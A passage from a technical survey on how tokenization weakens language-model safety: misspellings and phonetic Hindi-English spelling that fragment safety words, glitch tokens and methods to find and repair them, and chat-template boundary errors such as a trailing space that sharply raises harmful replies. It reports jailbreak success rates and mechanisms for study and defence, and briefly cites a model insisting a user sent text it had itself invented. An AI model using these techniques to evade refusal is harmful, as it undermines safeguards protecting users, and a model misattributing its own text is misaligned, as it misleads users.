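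The experiment started with requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, that the models refused in their normal spelling. A search then altered characters to fragment the safety-related words. On 80% to 100% of the requests, the first token of the reply no longer signalled a refusal, but only 48% of these flips produced a harmful reply (29% to 65% depending on the model). Multiplying the two figures suggests that roughly 38% to 48% of the refused requests ended in a harmful reply.

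Judging by the first token alone would have given about twice that rate. The first-token signal also predicted some models' behaviour better than others', with scores from 0.66 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.84 for all the models together. The success rates are uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction, but the ranking of the conditions was stable across three judges.

These rates come from a search for damaging misspellings, so ordinary typos should do less harm. Wolf and colleagues measured 19.5% after replacing eight random characters, which is closer to the effect of careless typing, but they used a different model and judge.

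Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. The scan could detect such prompts, as it caught at least 99% of those the researchers had planted at the levels of fragmentation used in the attack. If more than one in 10,000 examples were fragmented, a random sample of this size would have less than a 5% chance of containing none, so such prompts are probably rarer than that in these datasets.

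The detection rate applies only to heavy fragmentation, so the datasets may still contain requests with a typo or two. Companies such as Meta and Google also do not publish all their safety training data, so the public datasets are only indirect evidence of what their models learned.

Li and colleagues also altered chosen words and found that the disruption came from the safety-related ones. This fits their activation patching results, which placed the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of the layers. As a control, a tester can misspell the same number of characters in neutral words of the same request. If the model still refuses that version but stops refusing when safety-related words are misspelled, general damage to the prompt is an unlikely cause. The control can't show whether the fragments or the unfamiliar spelling caused the loss of refusal, because misspelling a word changes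 both. Training on fragmented prompts didn't resolve this either, because in three of the five models it restored refusal only by making them refuse harmless prompts as well.

### Phonetic spelling in mixed Hindi and English

People who mix two languages in their writing, a practice called code-mixing, often put both in the Latin alphabet and spell words as they sound, such as "dezain" for "design". In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) argue that models see plenty of this writing in pretraining but little of it in safety training. This gap is a spelling-related example of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization.

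They prepared 460 harmful requests in three versions: English, code-mixed Hindi and English, and code-mixed with the sensitive words spelled phonetically. All three versions placed the request in a hypothetical scenario, so the scenario cannot explain the differences between them. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it addressed the request. The last column of the table gives the share of replies to the phonetic version that were on topic, excluding refusals.

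| Model | Success, English | Success, code-mixed | Success, phonetic | On topic, phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 74.5% |

Phonetic spelling roughly doubled the success rate for GPT-4o-mini and Llama. Nearly all their replies stayed on topic, so these two models understood the misspelled requests and answered them. For Gemma and Mistral, which had already answered most of the code-mixed requests, phonetic spelling lowered the success rate. The share of their replies that stayed on topic also fell, from 89.4% for Gemma and 94.0% for Mistral on the code-mixed version. The misspellings seem mainly to have made the requests harder for these models to read. All of Gemma's increase in success rate over English came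 from mixing languages.

Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenization is the root cause. Their main evidence comes from Llama-3-8B, where they used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to estimate how much each input token contributed to a refusal. In the English version of one request, "hate", "speech" and "discrimination" contributed strongly through the eighth layer, and the pattern was similar in the code-mixed version. In the phonetic version, "hate" became "haet", which the tokenizer splits into [ha, et], and the contributions of the safety-related words dropped.

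However, the example does not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because its phonetic version replaces "discrimination" and several other English words with Hindi ones instead of respelling them. Aswal and Jaiswal also list "speech" among the words whose contribution was suppressed, but it keeps its normal spelling, so fragmentation of that word can't explain the suppression. "Speech" may have contributed to the refusal only when it appeared next to a recognisable "hate".

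Another weakness is that the researchers selected requests whose phonetic version usually succeeded and whose code-mixed version usually failed. Since the model usually no longer refused the phonetic versions, their input tokens might well contribute less to a refusal, whatever had caused the change. Comparing them with misspelled requests that the model still refused would be more informative.

Two more experiments in the same work suggest that the tokenizer is only part of the cause. Aswal and Jaiswal trained a probe at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless English prompts, then applied the probes to the phonetic prompts. Accuracy was about 50% at the embedding layer, where the tokens enter the network, rose to about 99% between layers 7 and 17, and was back to about 50% from layer 24 onwards. So the middle layers had recovered enough information from the fragments to distinguish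 harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the later layers either lost this information or stored it in a form that the English probes could not detect.

The researchers then retrained only layers 18 to 32, without changing the tokenizer, so that the model would respond to phonetic prompts as it did to English ones. On a separate set of 521 automatically respelled requests, the success rate fell from 46% to 22%. Fragmentation may start the failure, but whether the model refuses also depends on how its later layers have learned to process the fragments.

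### Separating fragmentation from spelling

A direct test of the root-cause claim would vary the spelling and the number of tokens independently. The toy vocabulary allows this for "hugs" and the misspelling "ugs", which has lost its first letter but still takes two tokens:

| | Canonical tokens | More tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, "hugs" | [hug, s] | [h, u, g, s] |
| Misspelling, "ugs" | [ug, s] | [u, g, s] |

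The refusal rate should fall from left to right in both rows if fragmentation weakens refusal, and from top to bottom in both columns if unfamiliar spelling does. Both effects may be present, and fragmentation may weaken refusal more when the word is already misspelled, which would appear as a larger left-to-right drop in the bottom row.

The top row is the retokenization test, which showed that fragmentation alone can weaken OLMo-2-7B's refusal. Measuring how much of a typo's effect comes from fragmentation also requires the bottom-left cell, a misspelling that adds no tokens. Aswal and Jaiswal's three prompt sets do not include this condition.

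A rare typo that keeps the token count the same is a better choice for this test than a common one such as "teh". Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer trained on web text may have a single token for "teh", because the typo is so common there. A model that has often seen "teh" is also familiar with the spelling, so the typo can't help separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of unfamiliar spelling.

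David and colleagues measured how typos that replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key change the activations inside three models. At the altered token, the activation rotated by an average of 43° to 56° from its direction with the correct spelling. A misspelling can therefore change the model's internal state considerably without adding a token. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. The prompts were ordinary instructions, so the results don't show how much such typos affect refusal.

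### Comparing kinds of noise

Zhu and colleagues compared how several kinds of noise affect reasoning, but did not measure refusal. They argue that fragmentation is the main reason misspellings reduce accuracy. In their main experiment, they altered 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard errors and to 56.9% with swaps. Inserting fillers such as "um" only lowered it to 84.0%, so extra words alone did little harm.

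A second experiment tried to hold length constant. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 maths problems with keyboard errors, and the same problems padded with neutral words to the same average length of 62 tokens. Accuracy was 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with padding, a small difference for 500 problems. Accuracy with letter swaps was 68.2%, higher than with padding, even though the swaps fragmented the text as much as keyboard errors did. In the main experiment, swaps at the same nominal rate had cut this model's accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%. Because these results are inconsistent, the length-matched comparison is weak support for the fragmentation account.

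Zhu and colleagues rely more on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, or by 2.84 after controlling for the change in token count. The prompts had between 5% and 30% of their words altered, and the regression did not control for that share. Prompts with more misspelled words have more fragments and more unfamiliar spelling, so either could explain the association.

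The most useful comparison for the root-cause claim is between different kinds of noise on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with 100 maths problems per condition. Homophone noise replaces words with others that sound like the right ones, as in speech-to-text errors, and scanning errors confuse characters that look alike. A clean prompt has a fragmentation score of zero.

| Noise on GSM8K | Words altered | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
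|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 95% |
| Homophones | 20% | 0 | 94% |
| Keyboard errors | 10% | 0.035 | 90% |
| Letter swaps | 10% | 0.048 | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 0.061 | 91% |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 0.154 | 93% |

Scanning errors at the higher rate fragmented the text about three times as much as letter swaps did, but lowered accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 16 for letter swaps, so the amount of fragmentation does not determine the damage. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is necessary for the damage but not sufficient, and that it does harm when it produces pieces that were rare in the model's training data.

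The homophone results are the evidence that typos must fragment words to do harm, but they don't separate fragmentation from unfamiliar spelling. Homophones added no fragments and did almost no harm. They are also normally real words with familiar spellings, so either the lack of fragments or the familiar spelling could explain the result.

In maths problems, typos can also cause errors by removing information. If a typo changes a number, the problem has a different answer, however the tokenizer splits it. In 237 cases with letter swaps, models that had answered the clean question correctly got the altered version wrong 77% of the time when the swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. The analysis also included the share of corrupted tokens, but whether a number was hit was the only significant predictor of errors. Part of the large loss from letter swaps may therefore have little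 to do with fragmentation or unfamiliar words.

The position of typos also mattered in a controlled test by Zhu and colleagues, who used maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Misspelling the relevant part of the problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while misspelling an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. Li and colleagues' finding about safety-related words follows the same pattern. Typos do the most harm in the words the response depends on, so a test that places typos at random will underestimate the risk from typos in those words.

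Replacing the fragments of each altered word with the original tokens brought accuracy back to the clean level in all four smaller models. The researchers note that this replacement necessarily restores the clean input. The result confirms that the models could still do the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the altered spelling or the altered tokens lowered accuracy, because the replacement repairs both.

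More capable models still have this problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5% with its reasoning mode off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. Altıntaş and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that size helped only slightly. On altered text, the models lost an average of 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy, respectively.

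### Comparing tokenizers

Another way to separate the two causes is to change the tokenizer while keeping the misspelling the same. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture and sources of training data but different tokenizers. One uses ByT5's tokenizer, which gives every byte its own token. A typo cannot fragment a word further for this model, because the word is already split into single bytes. If fragmentation were the whole cause, the model should perform almost as well on misspelled text as on correctly spelled text.

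On English text with noise such as typos, scanning errors and irregular spacing, the byte-level model lost 14% of its accuracy, close to the 15% average for all 14 models. On English spelling and grammar errors it lost 4%, against an average of 11%. Fragmentation could account for much of the harm from ordinary spelling mistakes but little of that from the broader mix of noise. The models were small base models answering variants of 40 simple questions, and the researchers did not test refusal, so the figures are only a guide to what a safety test might find.

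TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer overall, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens learned from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did well because it limits how many different token sequences can represent the same word. If so, a model may benefit when words are split consistently, even if they are split into several pieces.

Earlier work also suggests that tokenization plays a partial role. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports that a byte-level model scored an average of 8 points higher on misspelled questions than a token-based model trained on the same data, although the two also differed in architecture. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) describes a cleaner comparison, in which researchers trained translation models on correctly spelled text but varied how the tokenizer split it. This exposure to unusual fragments improved their translations of misspelled text by 1.6 to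 2.3 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, even though the models had seen no misspellings in training.

Some safety classifiers also misjudge lightly altered words. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found these errors in classifiers that use BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but not in those that use Unigram, which are vulnerable to other alterations.

The evidence on refusal supports a narrower claim than Aswal and Jaiswal make. Fragmentation can weaken refusal without any change in spelling, and it probably contributes when a misspelled request gets an unsafe answer. How much it contributes is unknown, because the studies that separate its effect from that of spelling measured accuracy or translation, not refusal.

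A tester with access to token IDs can check whether fragmentation explains a failure by restoring the correct spelling and splitting the affected words into as many tokens as the misspellings had. If the model still gives unsafe answers at a similar rate, fragmentation is enough to explain the failure. If it refuses, the cause may be the unfamiliar spelling or the specific fragments the typo produced. Different splits of the same word can have very different effects, so the tester needs to try several before ruling fragmentation out.

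## Finding glitch tokens and measuring their effects

A model can also fail on correctly spelled text in its canonical tokenization when the text contains a glitch token, which is a vocabulary token that appeared too rarely in the model's training data and makes the model behave abnormally. A user can trigger one just by typing the string it stands for.

### How a glitch token arises

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller or different body of text. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token occurs. In most models, training adjusts this input embedding only when the token appears in the training text. In the toy vocabulary, a fourth merge would have added "pun". If the model's training text never contained "pun", the token would stay in the vocabulary, but its embedding would stay near its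 starting value or shrink towards zero. A prompt containing "pun" would then feed the network numbers it was never trained to use.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to the problem in 2023, in LessWrong forum posts about strange tokens in OpenAI's GPT models. The best known was " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. When researchers asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to repeat this name, it answered "Distribute", one of many examples in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The same model answered sensibly about the game studio Nitrome, but began to discuss curry dishes when removing one space turned the name into the single token "TheNitrome".

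If glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's, the same tokenizer should produce more of them in a model whose training text differs more from the tokenizer's. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested the most suspicious tokens of many open models, including two pairs in which both models use the same tokenizer.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed glitch tokens |
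|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 tested |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 tested |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 tested |

The developers of GPT-NeoX trained its tokenizer and model on the same dataset, while OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on different data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in size and training method, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the pattern fits the explanation. A list of glitch tokens made for one model can therefore be wrong for another with the same tokenizer.

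Byte-pair encoding creates some glitch tokens itself, because it keeps the intermediate pieces of every merge. Once GPT-2's tokenizer had learned " TheNitromeFan", ordinary text rarely produced the shorter token " TheNitrome". A single document can also create a token if it repeats a string often enough. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of code models, to one file that repeated a string of placeholder Latin to illustrate long variable names. They suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to a merge.

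Spam can have the same effect on a larger scale. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains tokens that apparently come from Chinese advertisements, such as " 天天中彩票APP", which promises a lottery win every day. Such a phrase gets its own token if the tokenizer's corpus contains many copies of the advertisement. It becomes a glitch token only if the model's training data contains too few copies, for instance because the developer filtered out spam. If the spam stays in, the model may handle the token normally, and the token is only evidence of what the data contained.

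Incomplete byte tokens have a different weakness. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of text, the Chinese characters 上, 下 and 中 each take three bytes, and the first two bytes are the same in all three. A byte-level tokenizer can merge those two bytes into a token that stands for no character until another byte follows. This token may appear very often in the training data, but with only a few continuations. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, showed that models can mishandle such tokens when they appear in unlikely pairs. Testing tokens one at a time can't reveal this, and several detection methods skip incomplete tokens.

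### Searching the embeddings

The simplest way to find glitch tokens is to ask the model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, but this is slow for vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more. Land and Bartolo therefore first rank the tokens by their embeddings. Most models have separate embeddings for reading a token and for predicting it. In these models, an unusually short input embedding is a good indicator that the model rarely saw the token in training, because training usually includes weight decay, which slowly shrinks numbers that nothing else updates.

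Some models use the same embeddings for reading and predicting. For these, the method compares each embedding Eᵢ with u, the average embedding of tokens known to be unused:

dᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A distance dᵢ near zero means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. This measure works because every training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token. Tokens that are never correct all receive nearly the same updates, so their vectors move in the same direction.

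The second step verifies the 2% of tokens that rank as most suspicious. The researchers give the model several prompts that should make it repeat the token, and they confirm it as a glitch token if its predicted probability stays below 1% on all of them. In OLMo v1.7, they also ran this check on the whole vocabulary. It confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, and 175 of these were among the 993 most suspicious, so checking only the top 2% would have found 92% of them. Because OLMo's training data are public, the researchers could also compare the indicators with how often each token occurred in training, and the two closely matched.

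The method needs access to the model's weights and, for shared embeddings, a hand-picked set of unused tokens. Its verification step can wrongly confirm a token that the model knows well but never writes, such as the marker at the start of a text or a foreign word that the model translates instead. It also misses some tokens that cause errors in ordinary prompts, because its 1% threshold is strict.

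### Clusters, activations and gradients

Li and colleagues looked for a pattern among the embeddings instead of a single number. They tested the vocabularies of three tokenizers on seven models, asking each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks on it, and collected 7,895. In a plot of Llama-2-7B's embeddings, most of the glitch tokens lay close together.

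The GlitchHunter method links tokens with similar embeddings, divides them into clusters and tests each cluster for glitch tokens. It keeps the clusters that contain some and repeats the process until the set stops changing. This took 73% fewer queries than testing every token. Precision was as high as 99.4%, but average recall was 63.2%, meaning that the method missed more than a third of all glitch tokens on average.

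*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared activations in Llama-2-7B-chat for 6,425 glitch tokens and an equal number of normal ones. The attention scores, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token, had a different distribution for glitch tokens. So did the values in the feed-forward parts of the layers. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output, and similar deviations appeared in a Qwen and a Mistral model.

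GlitchProber compresses these activations and trains a classifier to recognise the abnormal ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.86 across five models. However, the classifier needs labelled examples, so someone has to run repetition tests on part of the vocabulary first.

The most recent of these methods, introduced by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token t and measures the entropy of the next-token prediction:

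H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that the model gives it as the next token. H is close to zero when the model is sure of its answer and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. To avoid measuring H for the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner starts from one token c and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours from the gradient, the rate at which H changes as the embedding changes:

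H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e꜀)

Here e is a token's embedding. The estimate is accurate only for small differences, so the search stays among close neighbours. The program tests the eight most promising tokens, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy and repeats the search from there. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten models by counting the glitch tokens among the first 2,000 candidates. On average, GlitchMiner found 980, Land and Bartolo's ranking found 886 and GlitchHunter found 83. GlitchMiner found far more than the ranking in Llama-2-7B-chat (532 to 186), but the ranking found more in Qwen2.5-7B (1,893 to 1,839) and, when the limit was 1,000 candidates, in Llama-3.1-8B. GlitchMiner's gain is therefore modest for most models. It can also miss a glitch token when the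 model assigns high probability to a wrong word, because the entropy is then low.

### Why the counts disagree

Three of these studies tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and reported very different numbers of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's count is for the base model, and the other two counts are for the chat version.

| Study | Condition for a glitch token | Tokens tested | Glitch tokens |
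|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% on every repetition prompt | 639 | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong answer to all three repetition prompts | 2,000 | 532 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong answer to one repetition prompt | 32,000 | 6,425 |

The difference comes partly from the number of tokens tested and partly from the test used. A model can fail a single prompt that demands an exact copy because of the prompt's wording, even if it knows the token.

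Adding the spelling and counting tasks raises the number of failing tokens further. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten open models and found 146,079 tokens that failed the repetition task and 265,098 that failed at least one of the three tasks. They argue that counting failures are mostly specific to certain tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passed. This doesn't show that the failing tokens were rare in training. Li and colleagues recorded failures on "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and on the common German word "wurden". The glitch tokens they found also made up more than 2% of the text in three widely used sets of training conversations. Tokens this common are unlikely to be under-trained, and the models may just be bad at spelling them.

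The tests can also count a refusal as a glitch. When GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word, Li and colleagues recorded a symptom called "incapacity". A safety tester should remove such cases by hand, because the model processed the token correctly and refused because of its safety training.

Glitch tokens also cause failures in ordinary tasks. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a fort-building game, but recognised the name when it was written as two words. The researchers then sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and used them in questions about a named entity, in sentences to copy and as identifiers in code. The average accuracy was 45.2%, and 70.7% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task. The experiment did not test normal tokens on the same tasks, so some of these errors may be due to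 the difficulty of the tasks.

### Repair by local retokenization

Deleting the merge rule that produces a glitch token can fix the problem by leaving the string in smaller pieces, but it can also break longer tokens that depend on the same merge. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, they fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens, but 9.7% of the normal tokens stopped working, and the total number of failures rose. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", which had worked well.

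GlitchPatch retokenizes only the known glitch tokens in a prompt and leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged. After the tokenizer has processed the prompt, a small program replaces each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that decodes to the same bytes.

The replacements come from a search done in advance. For each glitch token, the program ranks possible replacements by a quick estimate of their reliability and tests up to eight of them in full. It scores each one with 12 prompts about repetition, spelling and length:

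U = (failures fixed) / 12 − 2 × (successes broken) / (original successes) − 0.02 × (tokens added) / 8

Suppose the model originally passes 4 of the 12 prompts. A two-token replacement, which adds one token to the prompt, fixes six failures but breaks one success. Its score is 6/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 1/8 = −0.0025. The program rejects it because the score must be above 0.05. Without the broken success, the score would be 0.4975. The best replacement must then pass four more prompts before it enters the table of repairs.

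Across the ten models, this fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%, and reduced the share of the vocabulary that failed a test from 14.9% to 2.3%. GlitchProber's repair, which pushes abnormal activations back towards their normal range, fixed 24.6% of the tokens in the same comparison, though Zhang and colleagues had reported 50.1% on other models. GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because the program never replaces them. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors, and the average delay per request rose by less than 0.1%.

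The fix rate probably overstates the practical benefit, because the final tests used the same three kinds of task as the search, with different wording. Smaller tokens can also make spelling and counting easier for reasons unrelated to glitches, as Zheng and colleagues found when they split words into characters. But the repair fixed 82.2% of the tokens that had failed the repetition task, so easier spelling cannot account for most of the gain. In the tasks with entities, sentences and code, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, which still leaves about a third of the answers wrong.

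Some glitch tokens have no replacement. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens were single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens could spell. The table also becomes invalid when the developer fine-tunes the model or changes the vocabulary. And because the program changes only the input, it can't fix a model's trouble writing the glitch token itself.

### Effects on refusal

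Several groups have consistently found, across dozens of models, that glitch tokens cause garbled or irrelevant answers. There is much less evidence that they change refusals. Li and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 answered a string of punctuation marks with an insult, but this was one reply from an old model, and the prompt contained no harmful request to refuse. A model that answers a harmful request with nonsense has not complied with it. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for a software tool, describes random noise as the typical result when a glitch token enters a prompt.

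The most informative test comes from Tang and colleagues' work on GlitchPatch. They inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had GPT-5.6-Terra judge the replies. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 replies. The table shows the share of unsafe replies with no repair, with GlitchPatch, and with GlitchEdit, an earlier method that mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of its normal neighbours.

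| Model | No repair | GlitchPatch | GlitchEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

GlitchPatch does not change the text of a request, so the drop from the first column to the second must come from the tokens. Non-canonical tokens made refusals more reliable here, but less reliable in the tests by Geh and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues. A defect in the canonical token can explain this improvement, but a general effect of unusual boundaries can't.

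The experiment did not run the same requests without a glitch token. The models may have answered some of them anyway, so the 23.4% average in the first column cannot be attributed to glitch tokens alone. The experiment also did not include requests with a meaningless string of normal tokens, which would show how much any odd insertion weakens refusal. A tester can easily add both conditions.

Failing the vocabulary tests also seems to poorly predict whether a token affects refusal. A fourth repair method, which trains a small addition to the network, fixed about 73% of the glitch tokens in these three models, compared with about 60% for GlitchEdit. Yet 15.6% of replies were unsafe with the trained addition, compared with 8.8% with GlitchEdit. If refusal weakened because the model could not repeat or spell a token, the method that fixed more tokens should have prevented more unsafe replies.

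*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced GlitchEdit, reports a much higher average unsafe rate before the repair, 96.4%, and a rate of 2.9% after it. The same team wrote both papers, and the later one reports using the earlier procedure, but it does not explain why its rate without repair is only a quarter as high. The earlier test may have used the most disruptive tokens or several attempts per request, either of which would raise the rate. It is reasonable to conclude that some glitch tokens weaken refusal in some models, but not to give a typical size for the effect until another group repeats the experiment with the missing controls.

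### Which models have been audited

The most recent full audits cover open models, because most detection methods need the weights. The table shows Tang and colleagues' results for four models released since late 2025.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed the repetition task | Failed any of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
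| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |

For closed models, Land and Bartolo could only ask the model to repeat suspicious strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of them, and Claude 2.1 failed on some. None of the strings caused failures in the Claude 3 models, but the researchers had chosen them from Claude 2's tokenizer, so this result is weak evidence about the newer vocabulary. Ready-made tests have the same problem. The vulnerability scanner garak checks whether a model can repeat a fixed list of strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitrome". A model with a different tokenizer may split these into normal tokens and pass, even if its own vocabulary has defects.

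Tang and colleagues also found safety risks in commercial systems and informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The *GlitchPatch* paper says the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but it cites no audits for this. Its source for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, which can have other causes.

The LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the source for Opus 5, describes a failure on a prompt made up entirely of ordinary words, not a glitch token. The short prompt referred to text further down, but none followed. Instead of pointing out the omission, the model often wrote the missing text itself and then maintained that the user had sent it. One commenter suggested that the model had lost track of who was speaking, which would make this a failure at the boundary between the user's turn and the reply.

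## Checking the boundaries between user text, chat template and reply

A chat model's input consists of the user's message and the chat template around it, and the model's reply follows directly after. An error where these pieces meet can make the model misbehave, even if the tokenizer splits every word of the message in the usual way.

### Prompts that end inside a token

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the last token of "The sky is blue" is [_blue], where the underscore stands for the space. A model that receives "The sky is" can continue with [_blue]. If the prompt ends with a space, the tokenizer gives that space its own token, and the model would need to continue with the bare token [blue]. That token rarely followed a lone space in training, because the tokenizer normally merges the two. The extra space therefore shifts the prediction towards whatever usually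 follows a lone space in the training text, even though it adds no information about the sky.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, call this the prompt-boundary problem. It can arise whenever tokenizing the two parts separately gives a different result from tokenizing them together:

tokens(prompt) + tokens(continuation) ≠ tokens(prompt + continuation)

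In OLMo2-1B, the token [_world] has a probability of about 3% after "Hello". After "Hello wor", the token [ld] has a probability of 0.05%, because the tokenizer never splits "world" into [_wor, ld]. Typing more of the word makes the model about 60 times less likely to finish it.

English speakers can avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space after it. This doesn't work in every language, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are you going to finish that?* Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. The researchers asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15% of the Chinese cases when that start ended at a word boundary inside a token, and in 94% when they moved the cut back to the nearest token boundary. Larger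 models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because they have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

In a chat, the template puts special tokens between the user's message and the reply, so a space at the end of a message normally does no harm. The problem returns if the template itself ends with a stray space.

### A space at the end of the template

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this through a mistake in another experiment. They then tested 100 AdvBench requests on eight small open models and three larger versions, with the normal template and with one space added to the end of it. The table shows the share of replies they counted as harmful.

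| Model | Normal template | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

The change for Llama-3-8B amounts to three replies, which could be chance. In Vicuna-7B, the effect depended on where the space was. A space at the start of the template, or just before or after the user's text, left the rate at 3%. So a user could not cause this failure by typing a space, but a developer could cause it with a small mistake in the template.

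The space damaged Mistral-7B's other abilities much less than its safety. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 38.7% to 36.3%, while its rate of harmful replies nearly tripled.

Lin and colleagues explain that the model starts a numbered list instead of a refusal because a lone space usually comes before a number. They tokenized 10,000 samples of web text with the models' tokenizers and found that numbers followed a lone space more often than any other type of token did. They also found that no model began its reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the added space. Lists are also common in helpful answers. In a set of 365,184 chatbot replies with refusals removed, 27% contained "1.".

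The researchers also had to explain why two Llama models resisted. Llama 2 starts every reply with a lone space, so they suspected that fine-tuning had taught it to continue safely after one. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, but put a space token before each example for one copy. With a space at the end of the template, the copy trained with the extra spaces had a harmful rate of 23%, compared with 99% for the other, but it remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks.

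This experiment shows that familiarity with the lone space protects a model, but not that unprotected models fail because of lists. Some other results fit the list explanation poorly. In the paper's worked example for Falcon, the most probable token after the space was a line break, at 87%. Adding the letter "g" instead of a space also raised Vicuna's rate to 100%, and "g" has no obvious connection with numbered lists. A broader explanation is that an unfamiliar last token displaces the usual opening of a refusal, and a list is one of several things that can replace it. In the affected models, the most probable next tokens with the space overlapped little with those without it, which fits both explanations.

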